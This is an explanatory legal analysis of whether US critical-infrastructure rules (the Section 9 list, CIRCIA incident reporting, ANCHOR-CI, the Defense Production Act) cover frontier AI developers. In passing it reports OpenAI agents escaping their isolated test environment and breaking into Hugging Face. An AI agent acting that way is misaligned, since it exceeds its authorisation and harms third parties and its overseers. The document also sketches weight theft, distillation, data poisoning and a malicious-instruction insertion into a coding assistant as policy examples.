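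It's less clear whether there was also a cybersecurity incident at OpenAI. Nobody broke into its computers, but its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from outside systems, did things OpenAI hadn't authorised. A security team would probably call that an incident. The order doesn't define "cybersecurity incident", and the White House drafted the order with hackers, criminals and foreign governments in mind, so the department could reasonably decide either way.

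Suppose the department decided that it was an incident at OpenAI, and that future agents could do far more damage, perhaps by shutting down a power grid. A developer's systems could then pass the second test, because the catastrophe doesn't have to happen where the incident does. They would still have to pass the first test. If a developer ran experimental agents in a data centre that nobody else relied on, losing that data centre wouldn't debilitate the country, so the department couldn't list it.

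The difference between harm done *to* a model and harm done *by* it therefore matters throughout section 9. An attack that disables a model fits the order well, because Obama was trying to protect infrastructure from attack, but harm done by a model fits badly. If an AI agent attacks a dam, section 9 gives the government a reason to list the dam rather than the agent's developer, which is in roughly the position of a company whose software a hacker used.

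Some cases involve both kinds of harm. If a hostile government took control of a developer's agents and used them against American hospitals, the agents would do the harm, but only because of an attack on the developer. That attack would clearly be a cybersecurity incident, and its effects could be catastrophic. If the developer's systems were also important enough to count as critical infrastructure, this would probably be the strongest case for putting them on the list.

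Listing would probably help less with AI agents acting on their own than with foreign hackers. The department could warn a listed developer about hackers, but it couldn't use section 9 to make the developer keep its agents under control. Obama wrote that the order gives agencies no new power to regulate the security of critical infrastructure.

### Systemically important entities

Under NSM-22, CISA's list of systemically important entities also satisfies the requirement for a Section 9 list, so the two may be the same list in practice. But Biden didn't amend Section 9, and its description of what belongs on the list differs from NSM-22's in ways that matter to an AI developer.

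| | Section 9 list | Systemically important entities |
|---|---|---|
| What the government identifies | Infrastructure | Organisations |
| Cause of the harm | A cybersecurity incident | Any failure |
| Scale of the harm | Catastrophic regional or national effects | National and cascading effects |
| Exclusion for information technology | Yes | None apparent |

A developer might find it easier to qualify under Biden's description, which covers outages caused by a fire or a faulty update as well as those caused by an attack. The word "cascading" also describes what might happen if a model failed inside many other companies' products at once. If "failure" includes a system doing the wrong thing as well as stopping, a developer that lost control of its agents would also come closer to fitting this category than the older one. To qualify, the developer would still need to control critical infrastructure.

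It isn't clear whether the exclusion for information technology carries over to CISA's list of systemically important entities. Obama's exclusion applies to what the Secretary identifies "under this section", and CISA identifies these entities under a different document. Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't stop CISA from naming a developer that sold only consumer chat services. A developer could object that a single list can't satisfy section 9 if it includes entries that section 9 forbids. CISA could avoid the problem by marking which entries also count for the older list, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does.

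CISA keeps this list confidential too. The government's method for choosing entities is also hard to judge from outside, so outsiders can infer very little from a developer's size or fame about whether it is listed.

### What listing brings

A company on the Section 9 list gets some government help and takes on few obvious duties. Obama told the department to speed up security clearances for employees of critical infrastructure companies, with priority for those on the list. Clearances let staff see classified warnings about threats. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government apparently used the faster clearances to help the FBI talk to banks about a cyberattack in spring 2013.

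Listing can also attract attention from regulators. Obama asked agencies that regulated infrastructure to consider the list when they judged whether their cybersecurity rules were strong enough. He also asked for yearly reports on how many listed companies were taking part in a voluntary security programme. That attention could matter to a bank or a power company, whose security is already regulated, but it would matter less to a frontier AI developer unless Congress gave an agency similar authority over AI.

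President Trump's Executive Order 13800 told the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to find out what more they could do for listed companies. The public result is the Department of Homeland Security's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018). After meeting listed companies, the department recommended, among other things:

- an office to coordinate support for listed companies
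- better access to classified information
- better communication during incidents and more sharing of information between sectors
- work with companies to reduce risks from their suppliers
- incentives for companies to protect their systems, which could include reporting incidents to the government

A listed company could not demand these benefits, which were only recommendations. The department promised a working group to carry them out, but the summary is weak evidence that companies received them all. According to the summary, many of the powers agencies had identified were ones the government already used for ordinary cybersecurity problems. Some companies were sceptical at the time. In the Washington Examiner's *Industry presses DHS to do cyber reform the right way*, one industry source said "the jury is still out" and wanted to hear how the department planned to carry out the work.

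Access to classified information would probably help a frontier developer most. A company trying to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights would want to know what American intelligence agencies had learned about that service. The November 2012 draft of the order would have required the department to give listed companies relevant threat information. The White House replaced that requirement with one to explain why the company was listed, although other parts of the final order deal with sharing threat reports.

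Listing doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. That protection would take an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service warned that risk assessments published under the order might be used in court as evidence of how careful a company should have been. The list is confidential, which limits this danger, but a developer that had received a notice might find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

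### CISA's turn toward specific assets

Andersen, CISA's acting director, doesn't think the Section 9 list has worked well. CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes him describing how the government used to tell companies they were on the list: "Congratulations, you're with this company, and you're a Section 9 entity, isn't that fantastic?" He thought this was too general to support a useful conversation about risk.

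Andersen wants CISA to tell a company which function makes it important, then discuss the specific assets that support that function and how to make them resilient. His example was a bank, whose system for handling bulk payments matters far more to the country than one of its branches.

This is partly a return to the wording of the order. Obama asked for a list of infrastructure, but by 2018 the department was describing it as a list of "entities", which encouraged people to think of whole companies as critical. The department's 2018 summary had recommended looking at a method based more on functions, so Andersen was reviving an idea the government had been considering for at least eight years.

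If CISA applied the same approach to Anthropic, it would have little reason to call the whole company critical. It might ask which hospitals, banks and agencies depended on Claude, which servers and software handled their requests, and how quickly Anthropic could restore service after an attack. CISA could leave out a tool that made pictures for advertisements, even if it used the same model. It might also find that the most important asset belonged to Amazon or Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

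The approach is sensible, but besides sending a company a notice, CISA would need to know who uses each model and for what, and it would need enough staff. CyberScoop reports that the agency has had deep budget cuts, with more planned, and that in 2026 it was trying to hire 329 people. The first hires were meant to strengthen operational work such as infrastructure security and emergency communications.

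Obama's order still requires the Secretary to review the Section 9 list every year. Andersen didn't say that CISA would abolish the list, and he couldn't rescind the order himself. A frontier developer could therefore receive a notice under the old system while CISA builds the new one, and the public might never learn of it.

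## Would an AI developer have to report cyber incidents under the 2022 law?

A large AI developer such as OpenAI will probably have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but not until CISA's final rule takes effect. As of early December 2026, CISA doesn't appear to have published that rule. Under the version it proposed in 2024, any large enough company in one of the sixteen sectors would have to report, even if it owned no critical infrastructure. CIRCIA is therefore the main way that belonging to a sector can create a binding legal duty.

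### A law still waiting for its rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 so that CISA could see attacks across all the sectors and warn other likely victims. The law left CISA to decide which companies must report, and gave it 18 months from publishing a proposal to finish the rule. CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on 4 April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and then a target of May 2026 (Poireault, *US*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

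CISA missed a third target for the final rule in September. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

The final text isn't public, so the 2024 proposal is still the best guide to what the rule will require, though the requirements could change a good deal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, many comments on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer companies, reduce the burden and fit the rule more closely to other federal reporting rules. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross,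 the national cyber director, says "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to other federal requirements. His remark doesn't show whether CISA has also narrowed the rule's scope.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else reports voluntarily. If a developer's model weights were stolen today, it might have to report the theft under its contracts or other laws, but CIRCIA would not require it to.

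### A reference to a rescinded directive

The U.S. Code defines a covered entity as "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector, as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", that also satisfies the definition in CISA's final rule. No company can be a covered entity without a final rule. The statutory definition also relies on PPD-21, which President Biden rescinded less than four weeks after CISA published its proposed rule.

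The rescission of PPD-21 probably did not change which sectors CIRCIA covers. Courts often treat a statute's reference to a specific document as adopting that document as it stood when Congress passed the statute. The Supreme Court described this approach in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), though for references to other statutes, not to presidential directives. On that reading, CIRCIA still uses PPD-21's list of sectors. Biden kept the same sixteen sectors in NSM-22, so CIRCIA's coverage is the same whichever document a court uses.

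If a president added a seventeenth sector, companies in it could fall under CIRCIA immediately, provided the law's reference to PPD-21 extends to that directive's successors. If the reference is fixed, they wouldn't be covered on that basis until Congress amended the law.

The wording slightly favours reading the reference to PPD-21 as fixed. In the original 2022 version of the same section, Congress defined cloud service providers by citing a technical publication "and any amendatory or superseding document relating thereto". It added no similar phrase after PPD-21, which suggests that it chose not to include later versions. But PPD-21 let the Secretary of Homeland Security approve changes to the sectors, so Congress was citing a list that it knew could change. It would also be odd to tie a law about fast-moving threats permanently to a list from 2013. No court appears to have decided the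 question.

### The tests in the 2024 proposal

Under the proposal, a company in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report if it either exceeded the government's small-business size limit for its industry or met at least one sector-based criterion. CISA gave the example of a company that exceeds the size limit, meets none of the criteria, and still has to report. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*, differs at one point, describing the two as joint requirements for smaller companies.

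CISA would decide which entities are in a sector by using the sector-specific plans, which are very inclusive. The food and agriculture plan counts more than 935,000 restaurants and similar businesses and roughly 2.1 million farms. CISA expected its rule to cover only about 316,000 entities, so the size limit and the criteria would exclude most of these businesses.

Some commenters wanted CISA to cover only the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA made a strong textual argument in reply. It said Congress could easily have written that, since PPD-21 defines critical infrastructure, but chose the broader phrase "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector".

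CISA's reliance on the plans is easier to challenge. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that many of them date from 2015 and weren't written to define the sectors for regulation. A company that disagreed with CISA could go to court. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge would decide independently what being "in" a sector means.

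CISA reads "entity" to mean a person, business or other organisation with legal standing, and expressly excludes software, equipment and buildings. By contrast, a data centre can meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI as a corporation cannot.

**Exceeding the size limit.** The Small Business Administration sets a limit for each industry, in either annual receipts or number of employees.

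**Meeting a sector criterion.** For information technology, the proposal would cover a company of any size that does at least one of these things:

- knowingly provides or supports information technology for the federal government
- develops and continues to sell, license or maintain critical software, which includes software with privileged access to a computer or network and software that controls access to data
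- makes, sells or integrates operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines
- performs functions related to domain names

The proposal also has criteria for other kinds of company, including contractors that must already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense, for example because they handle certain sensitive defence information. A company that met any of these criteria would have to report, whatever sector it considered itself part of.

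### OpenAI under the proposal

OpenAI sells software and internet services, so it is probably in the Information Technology Sector. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* lists CISA's examples of organisations that might be outside every sector: advertising firms, law firms, political parties, graphic design firms, think tanks and public interest groups. OpenAI is not much like any of these.

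The size limit depends on the company's industry. The Small Business Administration has no industry code specifically for AI developers, and the closest is probably software publishing. In the table that took effect in 2023, a software publisher counted as small if its annual receipts averaged no more than $47 million, normally over five years. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion. Even if OpenAI had earned nothing in the other four years, its average would have been $740 million, almost 16 times the limit.

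OpenAI would still exceed the size limit under a different industry code. The limit for companies that host data and computing services was lower, at $40 million. The limit for most scientific research companies was 1,000 employees, which OpenAI also exceeds. Anthropic and Google would exceed the size limit just as clearly.

Size alone would therefore be enough, but OpenAI would probably also meet one of the criteria, because it agreed in August 2025 to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies. It would then probably still be covered if CISA dropped the size test from the final rule in response to complaints about the rule's scope.

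The weakest step is the first, that OpenAI is in the Information Technology Sector. If that sector included only companies whose products keep networks running, OpenAI might not be in any sector, and neither its revenue nor its federal customers would bring it under the rule. But CISA seems to read the sector more broadly, since a company can meet one of the criteria by selling the government almost any kind of software.

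### A cloud company and two small laboratories

Amazon Web Services is an easier case because it had a seat on the Information Technology Sector's council, and Amazon reported about $108 billion in AWS sales for 2024, far above the $40 million limit for hosting companies. AWS also supplies the federal government.

A large company in any of the sixteen sectors would have to report, so the doubt about which sector covers companies that lease out data-centre space would matter much less here. A smaller company's size limit might still depend on its industry code.

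Suppose a laboratory with 30 employees earns $5 million a year by selling a model that summarises legal documents. It is probably in the Information Technology Sector but far below the size limit for software publishers. It would have to report if it knowingly sold the model to a federal agency, but probably not if all its customers were private law firms.

The answer might change if the laboratory sold a coding agent. Programmers often let these agents run commands and change files on their computers, and an agent could count as critical software because of that access. A developer with 30 employees would then have the same duty to report as OpenAI.

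The size test could also miss a laboratory with a very capable model. For example, a laboratory with 60 researchers could raise $2 billion and train a frontier model without releasing it. It would count as small because it is a research company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and it might not even be in the sector, because it has no product. If a foreign intelligence service stole the model's weights, the consequences could be as serious as a theft from OpenAI, but CIRCIA wouldn't require the laboratory to tell CISA. The 2024 proposal has no criterion specifically for AI developers, but CISA could add one, perhaps based on the computing power they use for training.

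### What a covered company would have to do

A covered company would have 72 hours to report a covered incident, starting when it reasonably believes the incident has occurred. If an intruder copied a model's weights on Monday but the developer first reasonably believed this had happened on Friday morning, the report would be due the following Monday morning.

A company that paid a ransom would have to report the payment within 24 hours. This would apply even if the ransomware attack wasn't serious enough to be a covered incident, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If the company paid before its 72-hour reporting deadline, it could submit one report for both the incident and the payment under the U.S. Code. It would also have to update CISA with substantial new information and keep records for two years, according to Poireault.

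Congress made an exception for companies that must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only if that agency has an agreement with CISA. The exception could cover developers with military contracts. Cleared defence contractors already have to report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) within 72 hours, according to Mondaq. Without an agreement between the department and CISA, a developer might have to report the same attack to both.

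CIRCIA doesn't set a fine for failing to report. If CISA thinks a company has failed to report an incident, it can ask for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue, and a court can punish further refusal as contempt. The proposal also lets CISA refer a company to officials who can suspend or bar it from federal contracts. For a developer that wants government customers, that may be a bigger threat than contempt of court.

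All of this depends on CISA learning about the incident from someone other than the developer. An attack that shut down a popular chatbot would quickly make the news, but if someone stole a copy of the model's weights, nobody outside the company might ever find out.

### Which AI incidents would count

CISA's proposal defines a cyber incident as something that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. A covered company would have to report the incident only if it was substantial, which means that it led to at least one of these results:

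- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromise of its supply chain, its cloud provider or another company that hosts its data

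None of these results requires any harm to the country, so an incident can be reportable without being anywhere near debilitating or catastrophic.

**Theft of weights** would almost certainly be a reportable incident, although it fits the statutory definition of critical infrastructure poorly. It is a loss of confidentiality, and a developer would struggle to argue that losing its most valuable secret wasn't substantial. If the thief got in by compromising the developer's cloud provider, the unauthorised access would be reportable whether or not the loss was substantial. The cloud provider might also have to report its own incident.

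Copying a model through its public interface may not count as a cyber incident. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of requests and uses the answers to train an imitation. ARI lists this among the main threats to AI developers, and the White House warned in April 2026 of "industrial-scale campaigns" to do it. But a customer who sends requests through an ordinary account hasn't broken into anything, even if the developer's terms forbid using the answers that way. The proposal's definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. That exclusion isn't part of the definition of a cyber incident, but it suggests that CISA didn't mean to cover breaches of contract. Distillation would be easier to call a cyber incident if the attacker used stolen accounts.

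**Poisoned training data** might be reportable, depending on how the attacker introduced it. If an attacker broke into a developer's storage and altered the data there, that would be an attack on the integrity of information, and it would probably be substantial if the developer then trained an important model on the altered data. But an attacker could also publish misleading web pages and wait for the developer to collect them. Nobody would have entered the developer's systems without permission, and the developer would have copied the bad data itself, so it might be hard to show that anything had happened "without lawful authority", even if the resulting model was dangerous.

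In both cases, a developer might not discover the poisoning until months after releasing the model. The 72-hour reporting period would start only when the developer had reason to believe an incident had occurred, so a report could meet the deadline but come too late to help the model's users.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. ARI reports that only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. If CIRCIA's rule had been in force, Amazon would plausibly have had to report the incident because someone had altered its software without permission, though it could have argued that the loss of integrity wasn't substantial because it did no damage. Amazon's customers probably would have had nothing to report. If the instructions had run and given the attacker access to their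 computers, each covered customer would have had to report unauthorised access through its supply chain.

**When an AI agent breaks into another company**, the duty to report would fall mainly on the victim. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If CIRCIA's proposed rule had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had to report the intrusion if the effects on its systems or business were serious enough. The proposed rule excludes good-faith attacks requested by a system's owner, such as security tests, but Hugging Face had not requested one.

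OpenAI would have had a weaker duty to report, or none. A covered incident is one "experienced by a covered entity", and every result on CISA's list involves harm to that entity's own systems, information or business. Agents that left their test environment and attacked someone else wouldn't necessarily have caused any of those. OpenAI might have had to report if the agents had tampered with its own network, or if it had needed to take its services offline to stop them. Otherwise, CISA would learn under CIRCIA that a company had been attacked, but the developer of the attacking agents wouldn't have to explain what had gone wrong.

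As with the Section 9 list, an outage caused by a developer's own faulty update usually wouldn't count, because its engineers would have acted with lawful authority. The same outage would be reportable if an attacker caused it by flooding the service with traffic.

### Would an AI sector bring developers under the law?

The largest AI developers would probably have to report cyber incidents under a rule like the one CISA proposed in 2024, even if AI never became its own critical infrastructure sector. In August 2026 ARI argued that the president should designate AI as a sector, "subjecting it to incident reporting requirements" under CIRCIA, which implies that the requirements wouldn't otherwise apply to AI developers. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already in the Information Technology Sector, they would have to report because of their size once such a rule took effect. A new sector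 would add nothing to that duty, and even if the president created one tomorrow, they wouldn't have to report until CISA had finished its rule.

ARI's argument is stronger if there is real doubt about whether developers are in the Information Technology Sector. A developer that didn't want to report could use the narrow reading of that sector to challenge CISA. A new sector with AI in its name could remove that defence, but only if CIRCIA's reference to PPD-21 includes sectors that a president adds later. If the reference is fixed, the developer could reply that PPD-21 had no AI sector, and the dispute would return to whether the developer was in the Information Technology Sector.

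Creating a new sector would not by itself require a small laboratory with an unreleased frontier model to report. If the new sector counted, the laboratory would be in a sector, but it would still have fewer than 1,000 employees and might meet none of the existing criteria. CISA would have to write a new criterion to cover it.

CISA could write a criterion for AI developers without waiting for a new critical infrastructure sector, as long as the developers were in one of the existing sixteen. It would probably have to propose the criterion and take comments first, because the 2024 proposal gave the public no notice of it. Congress could settle the matter more firmly by amending CIRCIA to name AI developers, whatever their sector.

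## What else does classification bring, and what does it not bring?

Classification mostly gives an AI developer help and legal protection, apart from the future duty to report cyber incidents. Few of these benefits depend on belonging to a sector, because some laws use their own definition of critical infrastructure and others cover any private company. No classification gives the government control over how a developer trains, tests or releases a model.

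### Protecting information given to the government

If a company tells the government about a weakness in its systems, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (6 U.S.C. 671–674) reduces the risk that the details will end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The act covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to CISA with a written request for protection. CISA can't release this information under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

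The act uses the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, so a company doesn't need to be in a sector. It also covers "protected systems", which include services that affect, even indirectly, whether a critical facility can operate. A model that hospitals relied on might therefore be a protected system even if it wasn't critical infrastructure itself.

Suppose Anthropic told CISA about a flaw in the servers that hold Claude's weights. A journalist couldn't get the report from CISA. If a thief later exploited the flaw and a customer sued, the customer couldn't use CISA's copy directly as evidence, but could still demand the underlying facts from Anthropic in court. The government could also use the report in a criminal investigation or share it with Congress. The act wouldn't protect the information if an agency had used legal powers to make Anthropic hand it over.

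CISA checks whether each submission qualifies. A developer that submitted a report could therefore learn whether CISA thought the information concerned critical infrastructure or a protected system. The answer would apply only to that submission, but few other procedures give a developer any answer to this question.

### Sharing threat information with other companies

A second law protects companies that warn each other about attacks. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (6 U.S.C. 1501–1510), private entities may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with other companies. An indicator might be the internet address an intruder used or a description of how the intruder got in. The act covers private entities in general, so a developer can use it without being classified as critical infrastructure.

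Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists three of the protections: limits on liability for sharing, exemption from public-records requests, and safeguards for legally privileged material. The act also contains an antitrust exemption, so competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic can exchange details of a hacking campaign without worrying that a court will treat it as collusion.

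The protection may not cover everything AI developers want to share. The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and CISA's proposed reporting rule has the same exclusion. Two developers would therefore have a stronger claim to protection when exchanging hackers' addresses than when exchanging lists of customers they suspected of distilling their models. They could argue that the exclusion doesn't mention terms of service for business customers.

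The act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for months at a time. It lapsed during the shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension was part of a stopgap funding law, which was signed in September according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

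Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns. The House has passed a defence bill with a provision that would extend the act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the provision would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the act. In early November the Senate still hadn't begun floor debate on its own version of the defence bill.

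A lapse wouldn't make it illegal to share a warning, but the act would no longer protect companies that shared one. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that private exchanges and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the act. That seems unlikely after two short lapses, though companies might have behaved differently if they had expected a permanent one.

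Losing the act would also harm Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software vulnerabilities quickly. Industry associations lobbying for an extension wrote to House leaders in July 2026 that the administration considered Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk" without the act.

### Clearances and free services

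Executive Order 13636 speeds up security clearances for staff of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure as the statute defines it, so belonging to a critical infrastructure sector isn't enough to qualify. A developer with classified defence contracts can get clearances through those contracts instead. Either way, a clearance holder can see a particular secret only if an official also decides that they need to know it.

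Free help from CISA depends less on classification than it may seem. CyberScoop reports that designation as critical infrastructure "unlocks" incident response, help with keeping operations running, security software and threat intelligence, often at no charge. It also lists access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which is surprising because that monitoring programme was built for federal civilian agencies, and a private company probably couldn't count on joining it.

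Congress authorised CISA to help "non-Federal entities", not only owners of critical infrastructure (6 U.S.C. 659). It also left the decision to help to CISA's "sole and unreviewable discretion". OpenAI could ask for incident response today, and CISA could refuse even if officials agreed that OpenAI's systems were critical infrastructure.

Classification is still likely to matter in practice. CISA offers some services, such as vulnerability scanning, to critical infrastructure organisations and governments, and it has too few staff to avoid choosing whom to help first.

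### ANCHOR-CI and its councils

The Department of Homeland Security established ANCHOR-CI in a Federal Register notice of 1 July 2026. The department relied on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act (6 U.S.C. 451), which lets the Secretary create advisory committees. ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council, which cover sectors, cross-sector threats, industries that don't fit neatly into one sector, and regions.

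AI could come up in any of these. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggested a cross-sector council on AI threats. An industry council might suit the developers better, since their models and data centres involve software, communications and electricity.

Companies in each sector used to choose their own representatives. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) explains that a sector's lead agency can now recommend members, but CISA's director must approve them. The director can also remove members, and Smart Cities Dive reports that CISA can appoint extra ones at its discretion. A developer could therefore get a seat even if the companies already on the council opposed it. CISA must also include members of different sizes and from different places, which might help a small laboratory.

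ANCHOR-CI lasts for two years, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times. Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defence at the water industry's information sharing centre, said the limited terms were concerning. But section 871 puts a two-year limit on every committee created under it, and the previous advisory council needed regular renewal too. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) announced that council's last renewal, and the department abolished the council about four months later. The risk that a Secretary ends ANCHOR-CI early is probably bigger than the risk from the two-year limit.

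**Closed meetings.** The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires the government's advisory committees to meet in public. The Secretary exempted ANCHOR-CI from the whole act, according to the notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The reason is much the same as when DHS (2006) set up the old council and feared that open discussion of weaknesses would help an attacker. AFCEA reports that CISA must still post an agenda for each meeting.

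The exemption doesn't cover requests under the Freedom of Information Act. If OpenAI gave a council a document about its own security, a journalist could ask CISA for it. CISA would need another legal reason to refuse, such as the protection in the 2002 act.

Sources disagree about whether companies lost legal protection when ANCHOR-CI replaced the old council. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old council's liability protections, and WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, makes the same complaint in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old "legal protections", but it probably means the closed meetings, which it describes as the old council's main legal advantage.

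It isn't clear what liability protection the old council had. Section 871 lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but it doesn't grant immunity from lawsuits or regulators. Companies may have been relying on closed meetings together with the 2002 and 2015 acts. They clearly lost some confidence in their protection when the council ended. The oil and gas industry, for example, stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group.

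A seat on a council doesn't by itself make an AI developer's remarks there legally safe. To get protection from lawsuits, the developer would have to meet the conditions of one of the two acts. A frank discussion about why a model had misbehaved might not meet either act's conditions if it had nothing to do with an attack or the security of critical infrastructure.

### Can CISA's director put a company in a sector?

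CyberScoop paraphrases Matt Hayden as saying that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add companies to existing sectors, so his own wording may have been more precise.

The available accounts of the notice suggest that the director has a narrower power. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) describes ANCHOR-CI as an advisory body whose councils give "group advice and recommendations" to the Secretary. The director chooses who gives that advice, but this doesn't change which sector an adviser's company belongs to.

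In practice, having a seat on a sector council is also separate from being classified in the sector. Trade associations sit on the councils though most own no infrastructure, while almost all of the country's farms are in the Food and Agriculture Sector without a seat. Nobody seems to think the director could take a power company out of the Energy Sector by removing its representative from a council.

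Section 871 also gives the director no role in defining sectors, which NSM-22 leaves to the Secretary and the president. CISA's proposed reporting rule doesn't mention council seats as a test of who is in a sector.

Hayden was therefore probably right about seats but wrong, or misreported, about sectors. A seat could still have some value as evidence. If the director put OpenAI on the information technology council, OpenAI would find it harder to tell CISA later that it wasn't an information technology company.

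### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over private industry in the interest of national defence. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" over the years, and it now includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The Congressional Research Service sets out the main powers in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can:

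- require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders
- offer loans, loan guarantees and purchases to expand production
- demand information needed to carry out the act

The act has its own definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets whose "degradation or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security. "Degradation" is easier to satisfy than "incapacity", the term in the usual statute. A model that gave worse answers after an attack might be degraded even though it still ran.

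But the government can use these powers on a company without showing that the company owns critical infrastructure. If the armed forces urgently needed computing power, the president could require Amazon to fill their order before Anthropic's. Amazon's duty would come from the needs of national defence, whatever sector its data centres were in. The government can even make demands on companies that own no critical infrastructure, if what they supply is important to protecting someone else's.

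President Biden used the act in roughly that way in an October 2023 executive order. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large AI models, including the results of safety tests and the steps they took to protect model weights. The order mentioned the protection of critical infrastructure as one purpose, but he didn't first classify the developers as critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some lawyers had doubted that the act allowed such continuing reports, and no court decided the question.

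Classification makes slightly more difference to financing. The sections on loans and loan guarantees list "providers of critical infrastructure" among the eligible recipients. But a developer wouldn't need that label, because the same sections also cover contractors and private businesses in general. It would need a project that officials considered necessary for national defence.

The Defense Production Act was also close to expiring in early December 2026. Congress had moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in the same stopgap law that extended the 2015 sharing act. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031. The bill would also allow the president to put government contracts first only in declared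 emergencies and disasters, leaving less freedom to use that power on AI companies in ordinary times.

### Penalties for attackers

Classification can increase the punishment for someone who attacks a developer. Federal judges consult sentencing guidelines, which turn the facts of a crime into an "offence level" and a recommended range of prison time. Under guideline 2B1.1, a hacker convicted under the main federal computer-crime law gets two extra levels if the crime involved a computer used to operate critical infrastructure. A hacker who substantially disrupted critical infrastructure gets six extra levels and a minimum level of 24. For a first offender, level 24 means a recommended 51 to 63 months, before any reduction for pleading guilty.

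The guideline defines critical infrastructure more loosely than the statute does. It covers systems and assets "vital" to national defence, the economy, or public health and safety, and doesn't require that losing them would be debilitating. Its examples include telecommunications networks and banking systems but not AI. A prosecutor could argue that a model used throughout a region's hospitals was vital to public health, and the judge would decide.

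The sentence increase also depends on the kind of attack. Shutting down that model could bring the six-level increase. Stealing its weights might bring two levels for breaking into computers that ran a vital service, but probably not six, because the service would have kept running. The guidelines are advisory, and a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States has little reason to care about them.

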